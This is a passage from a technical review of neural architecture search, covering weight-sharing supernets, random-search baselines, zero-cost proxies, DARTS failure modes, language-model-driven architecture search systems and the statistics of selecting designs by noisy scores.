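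A supernet's rankings are also unstable. In *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020), the tau between one supernet's ranking and the true ranking moved between 0.1 and 0.7 during the last ten passes of training. In *Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020), researchers used a supernet to rank 10,000 designs, trained it for another tenth of a pass, and ranked them again. The tau between the two rankings was 0.547, which means that almost a quarter of all pairs had switched order. *SGAS* (2019) reports a similar problem with DARTS, whose rankings during the search and after final training had a tau of 0.16 for the simpler version and −0.29 for the version with the imagined training step.

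Yu and colleagues acknowledge one contrary result. In 2018, Gabriel Bender and colleagues found a strong correlation on CIFAR-10, using a different way of training the supernet and a small sample of designs. The usual training schemes may therefore be the problem, rather than weight sharing itself. Javan Roshtkhari and colleagues were still trying to make the sharing fairer in 2026.

### Random choice as a rival

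If the scores are this noisy, a sophisticated method of proposing networks may gain little by following them. Li and Talwalkar tested this by running random search in the DARTS search space with about as much computing time as DARTS used.

| Method | GPU-days | Mean CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search with a supernet | 9.7 | 2.85% |
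| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |

The 2.85% figure is the best of six runs, which averaged 2.92%. On the text task, random search with a supernet reached a perplexity of 55.5 in one run and 56.5 in another, against 55.9 for the DARTS rerun. DARTS still did slightly better on images, but the gap was much smaller than earlier comparisons had suggested. Random search had at most 24 attempts in the ENAS and DARTS papers, while early stopping let Li and Talwalkar try more than 700 designs. They also checked 12 recent papers from leading conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

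Yu and colleagues used an even weaker baseline, a single random design in each of ten runs, with no search. On text, the random designs averaged a perplexity of 60.13, worse than ENAS (59.88) but better than DARTS (60.61). On CIFAR-10, ENAS, DARTS and NAO all beat random choice, but by less than half a percentage point. Yu and colleagues conclude that none of the three significantly outperforms random choice. That is too strong for CIFAR-10, where ENAS and NAO did significantly better in their own statistical tests.

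Yang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method, they trained eight designs it found and eight random designs from the same search space, using the same training recipe. The random designs had higher average accuracy in 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain from searching was 0.69 percentage points.

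They then held the designs fixed and changed the training recipe. Eight random designs gained over three percentage points in accuracy between the plainest recipe and the most elaborate, which trained for 1,500 passes instead of 600 and distorted the training pictures. The best of the eight reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the record at the time. The elaborate recipe also widened the networks, which is a change of architecture, so training alone may not account for the whole gain. But a paper that introduces a new search method and a better recipe together can easily credit the search with gains that came from the recipe.

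The search space explains much of this, because people had already fixed the features that mattered most and left little for a search to find. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space, and all scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. A deliberately poor choice of operations lowered the results by only 0.18 points.

Guided search does help when the space is more varied and the scores are accurate. The 2020 survey *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* describes random search as less efficient than guided methods. Ying and colleagues simulated 500 runs of each method on their table, where every method could look up the results of training. The best methods, including Real and colleagues' evolution, matched random search's final result about five times faster and then kept improving. A random draw had about a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding one of the top designs.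 Random search is therefore a strong rival mainly where the candidates are nearly equal or the scores are poor. It remains a useful check, and Jeong and colleagues included a random-search variant in their 2026 experiments.

### Scores computed before training

Krishnakumar and colleagues compared their 13 zero-cost scores on 28 tasks, using 1,000 random designs for most tasks. Two of the scores simply measured size. One was the number of weights, and the other was FLOPs, the amount of arithmetic the network does for each picture. FLOPs and a version of the on-off code score had the highest rank correlations with accuracy overall. Several of the more elaborate scores did well on Dong and Yang's menu but did worse than the two size measures elsewhere. On some tasks, such as working out the layout of a room, all 13 did badly.

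One reason is that many proxies largely measure network size. In the DARTS space, the number of weights has a correlation of 0.95 with the on-off code score and 0.99 with Zen-score, another proxy, but only 0.47 with validation accuracy. A search that uses these proxies will therefore favor large networks much more than accuracy justifies.

Krishnakumar and colleagues tried to correct for such biases by dividing a proxy's score by the sum of the measure it was biased towards and an adjustable constant. In the five cases they report, the best constant raised the proxy's correlation with accuracy by at most 0.03, and choosing it required knowing the true accuracies.

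Combining proxies worked far better. A predictor fitted to the training results of 100 designs from Dong and Yang's menu ranked 1,000 others with a Spearman correlation of 0.640 when given only a description of each design, and 0.908 when also given all 13 proxies. The predictor used the proxies alongside what it had learned from real training results, so the search did not have to rely on any single proxy.

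Work from 2025 and 2026 has not changed this picture much. ZiCo's designers had reported that their newer proxy was the first to consistently beat a simple count of weights. *CoRA-NAS* (2026) retested the claim under one protocol and concluded that no single proxy reliably beats plain measures of size both in spaces where designs differ in structure and in spaces where they differ in size.

Combining proxies does not always help either. *ZAPS* (2026) reports that FLOPs and the number of weights correlate at 0.996 on Dong and Yang's menu, so a simple combination counts the same information twice. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) tests two ways of combining several proxies by vote. One did better in most settings, but the other did better on NAS-Bench-101.

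### Cells full of skip connections

Some proxies consistently push the search towards poor designs, rather than adding errors in all directions as a noisy score does. The all-skip cell that DARTS chose on Dong and Yang's menu is one example. Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, ran DARTS on four reduced menus and three image datasets. Three of the menus were simpler versions of the original and should have been easier to search, but DARTS still filled most connections with skip connections. The fourth menu offered a choice between a convolution and an operation that replaces its input with random noise. For CIFAR-10, DARTS chose the noise for five of the eight operations in a cell.

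In a space of 81 cells, all of which Zela and colleagues had trained beforehand, DARTS came close to the best cell and then moved away from it after about 40 passes. The blended network's validation error did not get worse during this time, so the usual defense against overfitting, stopping the search when validation error starts to rise, would not have worked.

Zela and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the validation loss as the architecture numbers $\alpha$ change. Rounding the blend at the end of the search moves $\alpha$ a short distance, which can raise the loss sharply if the blend sits in a narrow valley of the loss but does little harm in a wide one. They measured narrowness by the loss's curvature (the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives). Across 24 designs from one menu, curvature and final test error had a correlation of 0.867.

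They tested two main fixes. One monitors the curvature and, if it rises quickly, stops the search and returns the design from a few passes earlier. The other strengthens the penalty on large weights during inner training, which keeps the curvature low. This second fix runs the search with four penalty strengths and keeps the design that scores best on validation data after retraining. The table gives test errors on CIFAR-10.

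| Choices on each connection | DARTS | Early stop | Stronger penalty | Random search with a supernet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two preselected operations | 3.84% | 3.01% | 2.78% | 3.23% |
| Convolution or skip | 4.85% | 3.26% | 3.31% | 3.66% |
| Convolution, skip or nothing | 3.34% | 2.74% | 2.51% | 2.95% |
| Convolution or noise | 7.20% | 3.71% | 3.56% | 8.07% |

Both repairs helped on every menu here, but results elsewhere were mixed. On CIFAR-100, a version of the task with 100 kinds of picture, random search beat the stronger penalty on three of the four menus. On the full DARTS space, the penalty cut the error on CIFAR-100 from 20.58% to 18.01% but made no real difference on CIFAR-10, which people had tuned DARTS for.

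On a different task, estimating depth from pairs of images, choosing between two search settings by the search's own score would have meant choosing the worse network. Zela and colleagues ran the search with increasingly distorted training images. Between no distortion and the strongest setting, the search's score, which is the blended network's validation error, rose from 4.49 to 7.45, while the final network's test error fell from 3.83 to 2.33.

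### Cells that train fast

Short training can also favor wide, shallow cells, even though nobody asked for that shape. *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Shu, Wang and Cai, 2019) compared the wiring of well-known cells, including those from NASNet, AmoebaNet, ENAS and DARTS. Nearly all were wide and shallow, with most points inside the cell connected directly to its inputs and few long paths through it.

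To find out why, they kept the operations in each cell and rewired the connections at random. The wide, shallow originals learned fastest, and learning slowed as the cells became narrower and deeper. Randomizing the operations while keeping the wiring hardly changed the speed. They also give a mathematical explanation for a simplified cell without the usual nonlinear steps. In a deep chain, each layer multiplies the effect of the ones before it, so the slope of the loss can change more abruptly, which makes training steps less reliable.

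A search that stops training early will favor a network that learns quickly over a slower one that would end up equally good or better. Real and colleagues suspected that their scheduling had a similar effect, but here learning speed affects the score itself.

The fast learners were good networks, but not always the best. For every method except AmoebaNet, some of the random rewirings beat the original cell after full training. Shu and colleagues also rewired five published cells to be as wide and shallow as possible. All five did better on CIFAR-100 and worse on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 image categories, and four of the five did worse on CIFAR-10. Most of the changes were under one percentage point, and those on CIFAR-10 were no larger than the differences Yang and colleagues saw between random seeds.

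The preference for width may be partly justified. In Ying and colleagues' table of fully trained networks, which defines width slightly differently, average accuracy rose with width up to the maximum of five and was highest at a depth of three. The bias is therefore milder than the collapse of DARTS, but harder to notice, because the search returns a reasonably good network.

Shu and colleagues recommend scoring candidates by how well they perform once training has finished, but they did not test a way to do this that takes little compute. Jeong and colleagues retrain a shortlist in full, which ranks those designs better but doesn't help designs that train slowly and scored too low to reach the shortlist.

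## What changes when a language model proposes the designs?

Controllers, evolution and gradient methods all assemble networks from operations that people listed beforehand. A language model can write a network's code directly, so the search no longer needs a list. The newer systems run a loop:

1. The model reads the current code and the results of earlier experiments.
2. It proposes a change and edits the code.
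3. A program trains the new network and computes its score.
4. If the score has improved, the change stays and the next edit builds on it. If not, the program restores the old code.

The best-known simple version is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Its agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) works on one file of about 630 lines, which contains a small language model and its training procedure. A person writes and revises the agent's instructions. According to Garry's List, every training run lasts exactly five minutes and is scored on the same measure, validation bits per byte. This is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. A model that gave every correct byte a probability of one half would score 1.

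In a two-day run, the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to a guide by the software vendor Verdent that draws on VentureBeat's reporting. Together, the improvements cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 (a 2019 language model) from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The gain may not all come from architecture, because the agent can also change the optimizer, the batch size and other training settings.

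Other systems keep many programs at once. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, combines programs written by language models with automatic scoring and evolutionary selection. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a demonstration of discovery in mathematics and algorithms. In architecture search, systems of this kind work like Real and colleagues' evolutionary search, except that a language model writes the mutations.

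### From a menu to arbitrary code

In Dong and Yang's search space, a single mutation can turn a cell into only 24 others (six connections with four alternatives each). An edit to code can make the same changes, but it can also add a kind of memory, change how layers combine, or define a new operation.

Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, provide a fairly direct measure of what the menu excluded. Their system, LLMasTool, developed at Sony, started from ResNet, used Dong and Yang's training recipe, and allowed no network larger than the largest on the menu. After 100 candidates, three runs averaged 95.08% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.52% on CIFAR-100. The best of all 15,625 cells on the menu scores 94.37% and 73.51%, so no search limited to the menu could have matched those averages.

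Because of this freedom, many candidates fail. Every cell on the menu is a working program, but a language model may write code that doesn't run. In *From Memorization to Creativity* (Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026), a 7-billion-weight model wrote small image classifiers, and on average only 50.6% of them were valid. Code that runs can also contain errors that improve its score. For example, a layer designed for a language model might accidentally give that model access to the words it is supposed to predict, so several of these systems check for such leaks before accepting a result.

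### ASI-Arch and its composite score

ASI-Arch, from a group centered on Shanghai Jiao Tong University, drew the most attention to this kind of search. It looked for new forms of linear attention. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, compares each token (a word or part of a word) with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this work. Linear attention replaces the comparisons with a fixed-size memory, so the work grows only in proportion to the length, but it is hard to decide what the memory should keep.

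Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, divide the loop among several language-model agents. One proposes a design and writes its code, another trains it and repairs errors, and a third analyzes the result. The proposer starts from one of the ten highest-scoring designs so far and sees four more from the next forty. It also receives notes that the team extracted from about 100 papers on linear attention. The score combines three parts:

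$$\text{Fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + \text{LLM}_{\text{judge}}\right]$$

The first two terms measure how much a design improves on the human-designed DeltaNet in training loss and on test questions. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that flattens large gains, so that neither measure can dominate. The third term is another language model's rating of the design's novelty, efficiency and elegance, from 0 to 1. As the search progressed and the measured gains reached the flat part of the curve, this rating had more influence on the ranking, as intended.

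ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on networks of 20 million weights, and 1,350 of the candidates beat DeltaNet. The team retrained about 150 of them at 340 million weights and called 105 state of the art, meaning that those designs did best in its own comparison at that size. The whole project used about 20,000 GPU-hours.

The first version of the paper, in July 2025, was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* and counted 106 designs. It compared them to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts in 2016. A user on the forum Hacker News commented that a breakthrough of that size would not need its creators to make the comparison. The later version has a plainer title.

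The results also seem more modest than the publicity. Xu and colleagues trained their five best designs at 1.3 billion weights and averaged their accuracy over 14 tests. The designs beat DeltaNet by 0.07 to 0.97 percentage points, while Mamba2, a human design, beat it by 0.34. On the six tests that the search had not used, the five designs gained an average of only 0.29 points. Differences this small are hard to interpret. For example, Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below the original, mostly because of one test. The new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used at least 42% more memory.

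The system summarized its best designs as rules and applied them to three other families of network, which improved by 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points. This is better evidence that the search learned something general. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) applies a similar loop to training data and training algorithms as well as architecture.

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, returned to the same problem with a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. They wrote different scientific backgrounds, such as Bayesian filtering and dynamical systems, into the instructions of 16 agents. Each agent keeps private notes and can read all the agents' results. The next experiment usually goes to an agent whose recent ideas have raised the score, but agents that have had few chances get a bonus in the selection.

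In 80 rounds, the team found Context-First DeltaNet, a design to which four agents contributed. It adds a second, simpler memory to an existing human design and updates that memory before the main one. An intermediate version updated the main memory first, which improved text prediction but lowered the other scores, and an agent used that failure to choose the final order. With 1.3 billion weights, the new design beat the human one in every category of test.

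The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. During the search, the score for retrieving facts from a long text rose from 28.91% to 50.00%, but this test used a shortcut, checking the network's predictions at each step of a supplied answer. When the network had to generate the answer itself, the gain was about four points at the same size and less than half a point at 1.3 billion weights.

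### Familiar ideas

Open-ended code does not guarantee original designs. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the source of every component in ASI-Arch's designs. It traced 51.7% to the literature, 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments, and 10.1% to neither. Among the 105 best designs, only 6.6% of components came from neither source. These designs relied mainly on gates and convolutions, both long established. Language models tend to propose designs like those in their training data, and Yoshimura and colleagues built LLMasTool to counter this tendency. The ASI-Arch classification fits that pattern, although it is itself a model's judgment.

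LLMasTool gives the language model less to decide. A conventional program first extracts 1,422 modules from four public code libraries. It represents each network as a tree, in which a module can contain smaller modules, and allows a few kinds of edit, such as swapping or inserting a module. An algorithm picks the kind of edit and often the place, and the language model fills in the details.

The algorithm uses Thompson sampling to choose which kind of edit to try, based on how often each kind has helped before. For each kind, it keeps a probability distribution, Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$), over the chance that the edit will help, where $\alpha$ is one plus the number of past successes and $\beta$ is one plus the number of failures. It then draws a random value from each distribution and picks the edit with the highest value. Suppose inserting a module has helped in three of four attempts and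 swapping one has helped in one of four. The averages of the two distributions are then 4/6 and 2/6, so the algorithm usually inserts but sometimes swaps.

Yoshimura and colleagues tested the parts separately. Each search started from a small human-designed network, made 100 designs, and scored them after one pass through a set of photographs in 100 categories.

| Method of making the next design | Best accuracy |
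|---|---|
| None (the starting network) | 24.21% |
| The model writes code | 28.62% |
| The model chooses any edit to the tree | 33.44% |
| An algorithm picks the direction, using prompts that follow or oppose the model's usual ideas | 34.00% |
| The same, plus prompts that leave the model little choice | 36.18% |
| The same, plus repeating kinds of edit that worked | 38.86% |
| The same, plus Thompson sampling | 40.78% |

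Results here were better when the search relied less on the model. But the model, Qwen3-8B, is small, and a stronger one might do better with the same freedom. The full method fell to 33.21% when limited to basic operations and the starting network's modules, so much of its success came from recombining parts that people had already designed.

Khalid and colleagues tried to change what the model tends to write by retraining it. In each of 22 cycles, their model wrote classifiers with at most 500,000 weights, and the system trained each one for a single pass through CIFAR-10. Classifiers that exceeded 40% accuracy and were not near-copies of earlier code were added to the model's training data for the next cycle. Zoph and Le's controller also had its weights updated in response to scores, whereas the language models in the other systems here stay fixed. Average accuracy rose from 28.1% in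 the first cycle to 49.5% in the last, and 455 new designs passed the filters. However, the share of valid programs fell from a peak of 74.5% to 41.8% by the end, which Khalid and colleagues attribute to overspecialization. Because they did not train the designs fully, the result shows that the model learned to write networks that improve quickly early in training, but not whether those networks would be more accurate after full training.

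In AgentNAS, a language model first designs a network and a search space, and conventional search then takes over. Jeong and colleagues tested it on 17 tasks, including image classification, heart recordings and physics simulations, and it had the best result on 11. The language model's design alone beat the best published result on 10. The search then cut the error from 45.08% to 38.71% on a task with images projected onto a sphere, but it brought no improvement on two other tasks.

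The language model improved its designs quickly, then reached a plateau where conventional search could still make progress. Jeong and colleagues argue that this happens because the model's proposals are almost independent guesses, while evolution systematically tests how choices work together. All five language models they tried could write a good first design, but the weaker ones sometimes failed to produce a usable search space.

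### Starting from nothing

EvoTreeNAD removes the human-written search space and the starting network. One language model proposes a design from a description of the task, with the dataset's name hidden, and another writes the code. Each design becomes a node in a tree, with later modifications as its descendants.

To choose what to modify next, the program starts at the root and follows the most promising branch until it reaches a design with room for another child. It judges a branch by the average score of its best members:

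$$V(s) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} x_{[i]}, \qquad k = \max(1, \lceil \tau n \rceil)$$

Here $n$ is the number of designs in the branch that begins at design $s$, $x_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th highest score among them, and $\tau$ is the fraction that counts. For example, if a branch has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\tau$ is one half, its value is 0.85, the average of the top two scores. The average of all four would be 0.55. A branch can therefore keep a high value despite some failures, but a single lucky success matters less as the branch grows.

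The best resulting network had a test error of 2.05% on CIFAR-10 and used 7.03 million weights. A smaller one with 2.25 million weights reached 2.38%, while DARTS reached 2.76% with 3.3 million. These figures come from different training recipes, which can affect error more than the design does. ProxylessNAS, a gradient method from 2018, had already reached 2.08%. The result is strong evidence that a language model can design a competitive classifier without a menu, but much weaker evidence that its designs are better than those found with a menu.

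### Ten weeks with one agent

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) examines how an agent behaved over a long project at University College Dublin, while most of the other papers describe the designs that a search found. Safdar and Saadeldin gave a single agent every research task, from proposing ideas to interpreting results, and published a record of each experiment and each human intervention.

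The agent had to improve an unusual image classifier, a vision transformer that could compare only channels (the parallel grids of numbers that each layer computes). Vision transformers normally compare different positions in a picture. Safdar and Saadeldin chose the problem partly because standard recipes would not fit it.

For each experiment, the agent read its log, wrote down one proposed change and the reason for it, edited the settings or code, and submitted a training job. A script woke the agent when the job finished. The agent kept the change if validation accuracy beat the current best and reversed it otherwise. The project took about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours. Half of the substantial training runs took less than about two and a half hours, and the longest took six days.

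| Phase | Pictures | Recorded experiments | Changes kept | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 42 | 15 | 69.67% | 95.10% |
| 1b | CIFAR-10 | 21 | 8 | 95.10% | 96.59% |
| 2 | CIFAR-100 | 31 | 10 | 81.34% | 83.37% |
| 3 | ImageNet | 17 | 2 | 77.65% | 77.91% |

The first experiment produced 21.41 of the 26.92 points gained on CIFAR-10, or about 80%. It added to the attention blocks a feedforward layer, which processes each token separately and is found in almost every transformer. The experiment is logged as a change of settings, so the agent turned on an option already included in the code that people supplied. This was a sensible thing to try first, but the size of the gain reflects the weak starting network as much as the agent. The network also grew from 1.72 million weights to 5.99 million during the first phase, which probably helped.

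The remaining gains were small. On CIFAR-10, the agent kept 23 changes, 11 of which raised accuracy by 0.12 points or less. In tests on the DARTS space by Antoine Yang and colleagues, changing only the random seed shifted accuracy by an average of 0.13 points. Since the agent normally ran each experiment once, some of the improvements it kept may have been luck.

The first phase stalled after 13 experiments. The agent tried 29 more variations, mostly of settings, and kept six. It did not detect that this line of work was exhausted. People then gave it access to research papers, encouraged it to change the code, and required it to cite a source for each idea or state that it had none. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%. All three changes were made at once, so nobody can tell which had the largest effect.

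The full record of interventions is short:

| When | What people did |
|---|---|
| Start of phase 1 | Wrote the research question, design constraints, budgets and experimental procedure |
| During phase 1 | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job |
| Before phase 1b | Gave it access to papers, required sources and permitted code changes |
| Before phase 2 | Allowed a larger network, chose a harder dataset and told the agent to retune the training |
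| During phase 2 | Pointed out a plateau and asked for structural ideas |
| During phase 2 | Required the agent to reread its whole log each session, and introduced a summary for it to maintain |
| Before phase 3 | Required bold ideas and a novelty check, and supplied five example directions |
| Start of phase 3 | Switched to ImageNet |
| End of phase 3 | Stopped the project |

People also spent one to two hours a day watching for faults during active phases. Safdar and Saadeldin call the interventions strategic and credit the agent with all the tactical decisions. The log supports that division, but the agent handled strategic decisions badly. People had to tell it when to change direction, which mattered when the dataset changed from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. Turning off Mixup, a training aid that blends pictures together, had raised accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10. The agent kept Mixup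 off for CIFAR-100, where turning it back on raised accuracy by 0.77 points.

The agent was no longer limited to a menu of operations, but the five example directions in its instructions still shaped most of what it did. They were extra stages that compress the picture, low-rank attention (which does the comparison through a smaller table of numbers), attention to only the strongest matches, a mix of local and global attention, and linear or related forms of attention. The instructions presented these as illustrations and asked for new ideas, but the agent tried versions of all five, most of them within its first eight numbered experiments. The only two changes it kept in this phase used low-rank attention, adapted from a published method called Linformer.

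After its second success, the agent tried five variations on the same block, and all of them failed. In its notes, it repeatedly called for a "fundamentally different" kind of operation, but then it proposed another small modification. Earlier, it had also switched to safer ideas after bold ones failed, even when the instructions allowed another attempt. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the procedure, which allowed only one current design and one change at a time, and some of it to the agent.

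These results come from one run of one agent on one problem. Safdar and Saadeldin did not vary the procedure or give the same task to a human researcher. A second run could have gone differently, so the 80% figure and the length of the plateau may not carry over to other projects.

### What people still fix

Even when people don't give the model a fixed list of options, they still set requirements that can narrow the designs considerably. In Liu, An and colleagues' search, agents could rewrite the memory mechanism but had to keep the network's depth, width and feedforward layers. EvoTreeNAD's designs can take any internal form, but people fix the inputs, outputs, data and training procedure.

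People also choose the score. When Liu, An and colleagues repeated their search with only text prediction in the score, leaving out common-sense questions and retrieval, the agents found a different design. Its perplexity on one of the two text collections was 46.40, much better than the original design's 52.33. It was slightly worse on the other collection, and also worse at common-sense questions (42.25% against 43.29%) and retrieval (26.73% against 29.76%). Each search ran only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

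The rule for keeping or discarding designs also affects the results. The Dublin rule accepts only immediate improvements, so it rejects any change that hurts at first but makes a later improvement possible. Yu, Jiu and colleagues compared four rules on CIFAR-10, using the same language model and three runs of 100 designs for each. Writing every design from scratch gave an average accuracy of 96.71%. Generating several variants and continuing only from the best gave 96.77%. EvoTreeNAD's rule, which can return to an older branch, gave 97.25%, and its worst run beat the best run of every other rule. The fourth rule also kept old branches but judged each by its plain average. It gave only 96.32%, so keeping old branches was not enough by itself.

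Finally, people set the budget for each experiment and for the whole search. Autoresearch allows five minutes of training, ASI-Arch first tests networks of 20 million weights, and AgentNAS gives each candidate at most an hour on one GPU during its search. Liu, An and colleagues reject any design that takes 1.2 times as long per training step as the human baseline. Such limits preserve the older searches' bias towards networks that learn quickly, and put designs that work better only in larger networks at a disadvantage.

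## How tightly does a score constrain what is found?

People choose the score in all of these systems, but fairly simple mathematics limits how much of the finished design that choice can determine.

### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one item out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits. In Dong and Yang's search space, a cell is defined by six choices among five operations, so there are 15,625 possible cells and specifying one takes 13.9 bits. If a search scores all of them and returns the best, the score can determine the whole cell.

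In larger search spaces, picking the candidate with the best score doesn't supply enough information to specify a design. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 image networks, and picking the best of them supplies at most 13.6 bits. Their space of recurrent cells held about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> designs, so specifying one takes 55.7 bits, but picking the best of 15,000 candidates supplies only 13.9. The other 42 bits have to come from whatever generated the candidates.

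The figure of 13.6 bits covers only the final pick. That is the full count for random search, but Zoph and Le also used the scores to train the controller that proposed later candidates. An accuracy measured on 5,000 pictures can take 5,001 values, so each score could carry up to 12.3 bits, and all the scores in the image search could carry up to about 157,000. Much of that would be noise or repetition, so the useful amount was probably far smaller.

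Agents that keep or discard one change at a time get at most one bit of information from each verdict. Autoresearch kept 20 of 700 changes, and recording which 20 takes about 128 bits, as much as 16 characters of plain text. The file it edits has about 630 lines, or perhaps 25,000 characters, so the verdicts can account for very little of its contents. The rest came from Karpathy's starting code and the language model, which had learned from a great deal of existing code and research.

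The one-bit limit applies only to the keep-or-discard rule. The agent can usually also read the exact score, the training curve and any error messages, and it may learn a lot from them.

A bit count also doesn't measure importance. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, a single verdict accounted for about 80% of the CIFAR-10 gain, even though it too carried at most one bit.

The same count limits how misleading a score can be. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a model that $k$ bits can describe will, with high probability, overfit a test set of $N$ examples by at most $c\sqrt{k/N}$, where $c$ is a small constant. A standard bound on average overfitting gives $c \approx 0.59$, so with 13.6 bits and 5,000 validation pictures, the average is at most about 3.1 percentage points.

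This assumes that the candidates don't depend on earlier scores. When they do, the information adds up query by query, as *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) shows, so an analyst could limit the total in advance. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a leaderboard for machine learning competitions that limits the flow of information by showing a new score only if an entry beats the previous best by a set margin. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that this helps because most entries leave the leaderboard unchanged, so a full record needs only the few steps at which it changed. The 128 bits for autoresearch come from the same kind of count.

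### Designs that tie

A score can't distinguish between tied designs. Some ties are exact because different cells can define the same network. Dong and Yang's 15,625 cells, for example, include only 6,466 distinct networks. Other ties are within the noise of training. Ying and colleagues trained each of their roughly 423,000 designs three times. The best design had an average test accuracy of 94.32%, and 11 others were within two standard errors of it (a standard error is the typical error of an average).

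Specifying one design in this table takes 18.7 bits. Narrowing the table to the top twelve takes 15.1 of those bits, so the score leaves 3.6 undetermined. That is a tight constraint, but finding those twelve required three full training runs of every design. If the same fraction tied for first place in a space of 10<sup>20</sup> designs, about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> designs would be tied.

Most searches train each candidate once, which makes the tied group larger. Dushatskiy, Alderliesten and Bosman (2022), in *Heed the Noise in Performance Evaluations in Neural Architecture Search*, took the networks that one search visited while designing a program to outline the prostate in medical scans, and trained them with two different random seeds. Among the top 20%, the two resulting rankings had a Spearman correlation below 0.1, and designs from Ying and colleagues' table gave a similar result. Looking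 only at the top fifth lowers any correlation because the networks there are so alike, but a search makes its final choice from that group.

When designs tie on the score, something else determines which one is selected, such as the random seed or the order in which candidates finish training. This does no harm if the designs are equal in everything else that people care about. But two equally accurate networks may differ in, for example, how well they handle distorted pictures, and then the arbitrary selection matters.

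### The winner's curse

Picking the highest score favors lucky candidates, so the winner usually looks better than it is. If 1,000 candidates are equally good and each score includes independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.2$ percentage points, the top scorer wins only because of noise. That much noise is realistic, since *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (2020) reports an average standard deviation of 0.16 points across 500 designs from the DARTS space, each trained with five seeds.

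Let $\Phi(x)$ be the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$ standard deviations. The chance that all 1,000 noise values fall below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^{1000}$. At $x = 3.2$, $\Phi(x)$ is about 0.9993, and 0.9993<sup>1000</sup> is about one half, so the largest value is as likely to be above 3.2 standard deviations as below. Its average is slightly higher:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{largest noise}] = \sigma \int x \, N \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{N-1} \, dx \approx 3.24\,\sigma = 0.65 \quad \text{for } N = 1000$$

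Here $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. The winner therefore looks about 0.65 points better than it is, although it is no better than the others. This gap grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 0.31 points for 10 to 0.50 for 100 and 0.77 for 10,000. A rough upper limit is $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, which gives 0.74 for 1,000 candidates.

Real candidates differ in true accuracy. Suppose these accuracies also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation $\tau$. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$, and the winner's score is on average 3.24 of these standard deviations above the mean. The real share of this lead is $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)$, by the rule in Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case. The table keeps the noise at 0.2 and gives all figures in percentage points.

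| Spread of true accuracy ($\tau$) | Winner's apparent lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 1.45 | 1.16 | 0.29 |

So selection on a noisy score still finds better designs, as long as the candidates really differ in quality. Training each candidate several times can help, even when it means trying fewer of them. With $\tau = 0.2$ and a budget of 1,000 training runs, scoring 200 candidates by the average of five runs raises the real gain from 0.46 to 0.50. Dushatskiy and colleagues tested this trade-off with four search methods and two sets of medical scans. Keeping the total number of runs fixed, they trained each candidate once, five times or fifteen times, and varied the seeds and the validation scans. All four methods found better networks when the scores were less noisy.

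Noise can also change which search method looks best. In *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search* (2020), a simple method that moves from one design to a neighboring one beat all the others on two benchmarks once the researchers removed most of the noise. With the usual noise, it only matched Bayesian optimization, a more elaborate method.

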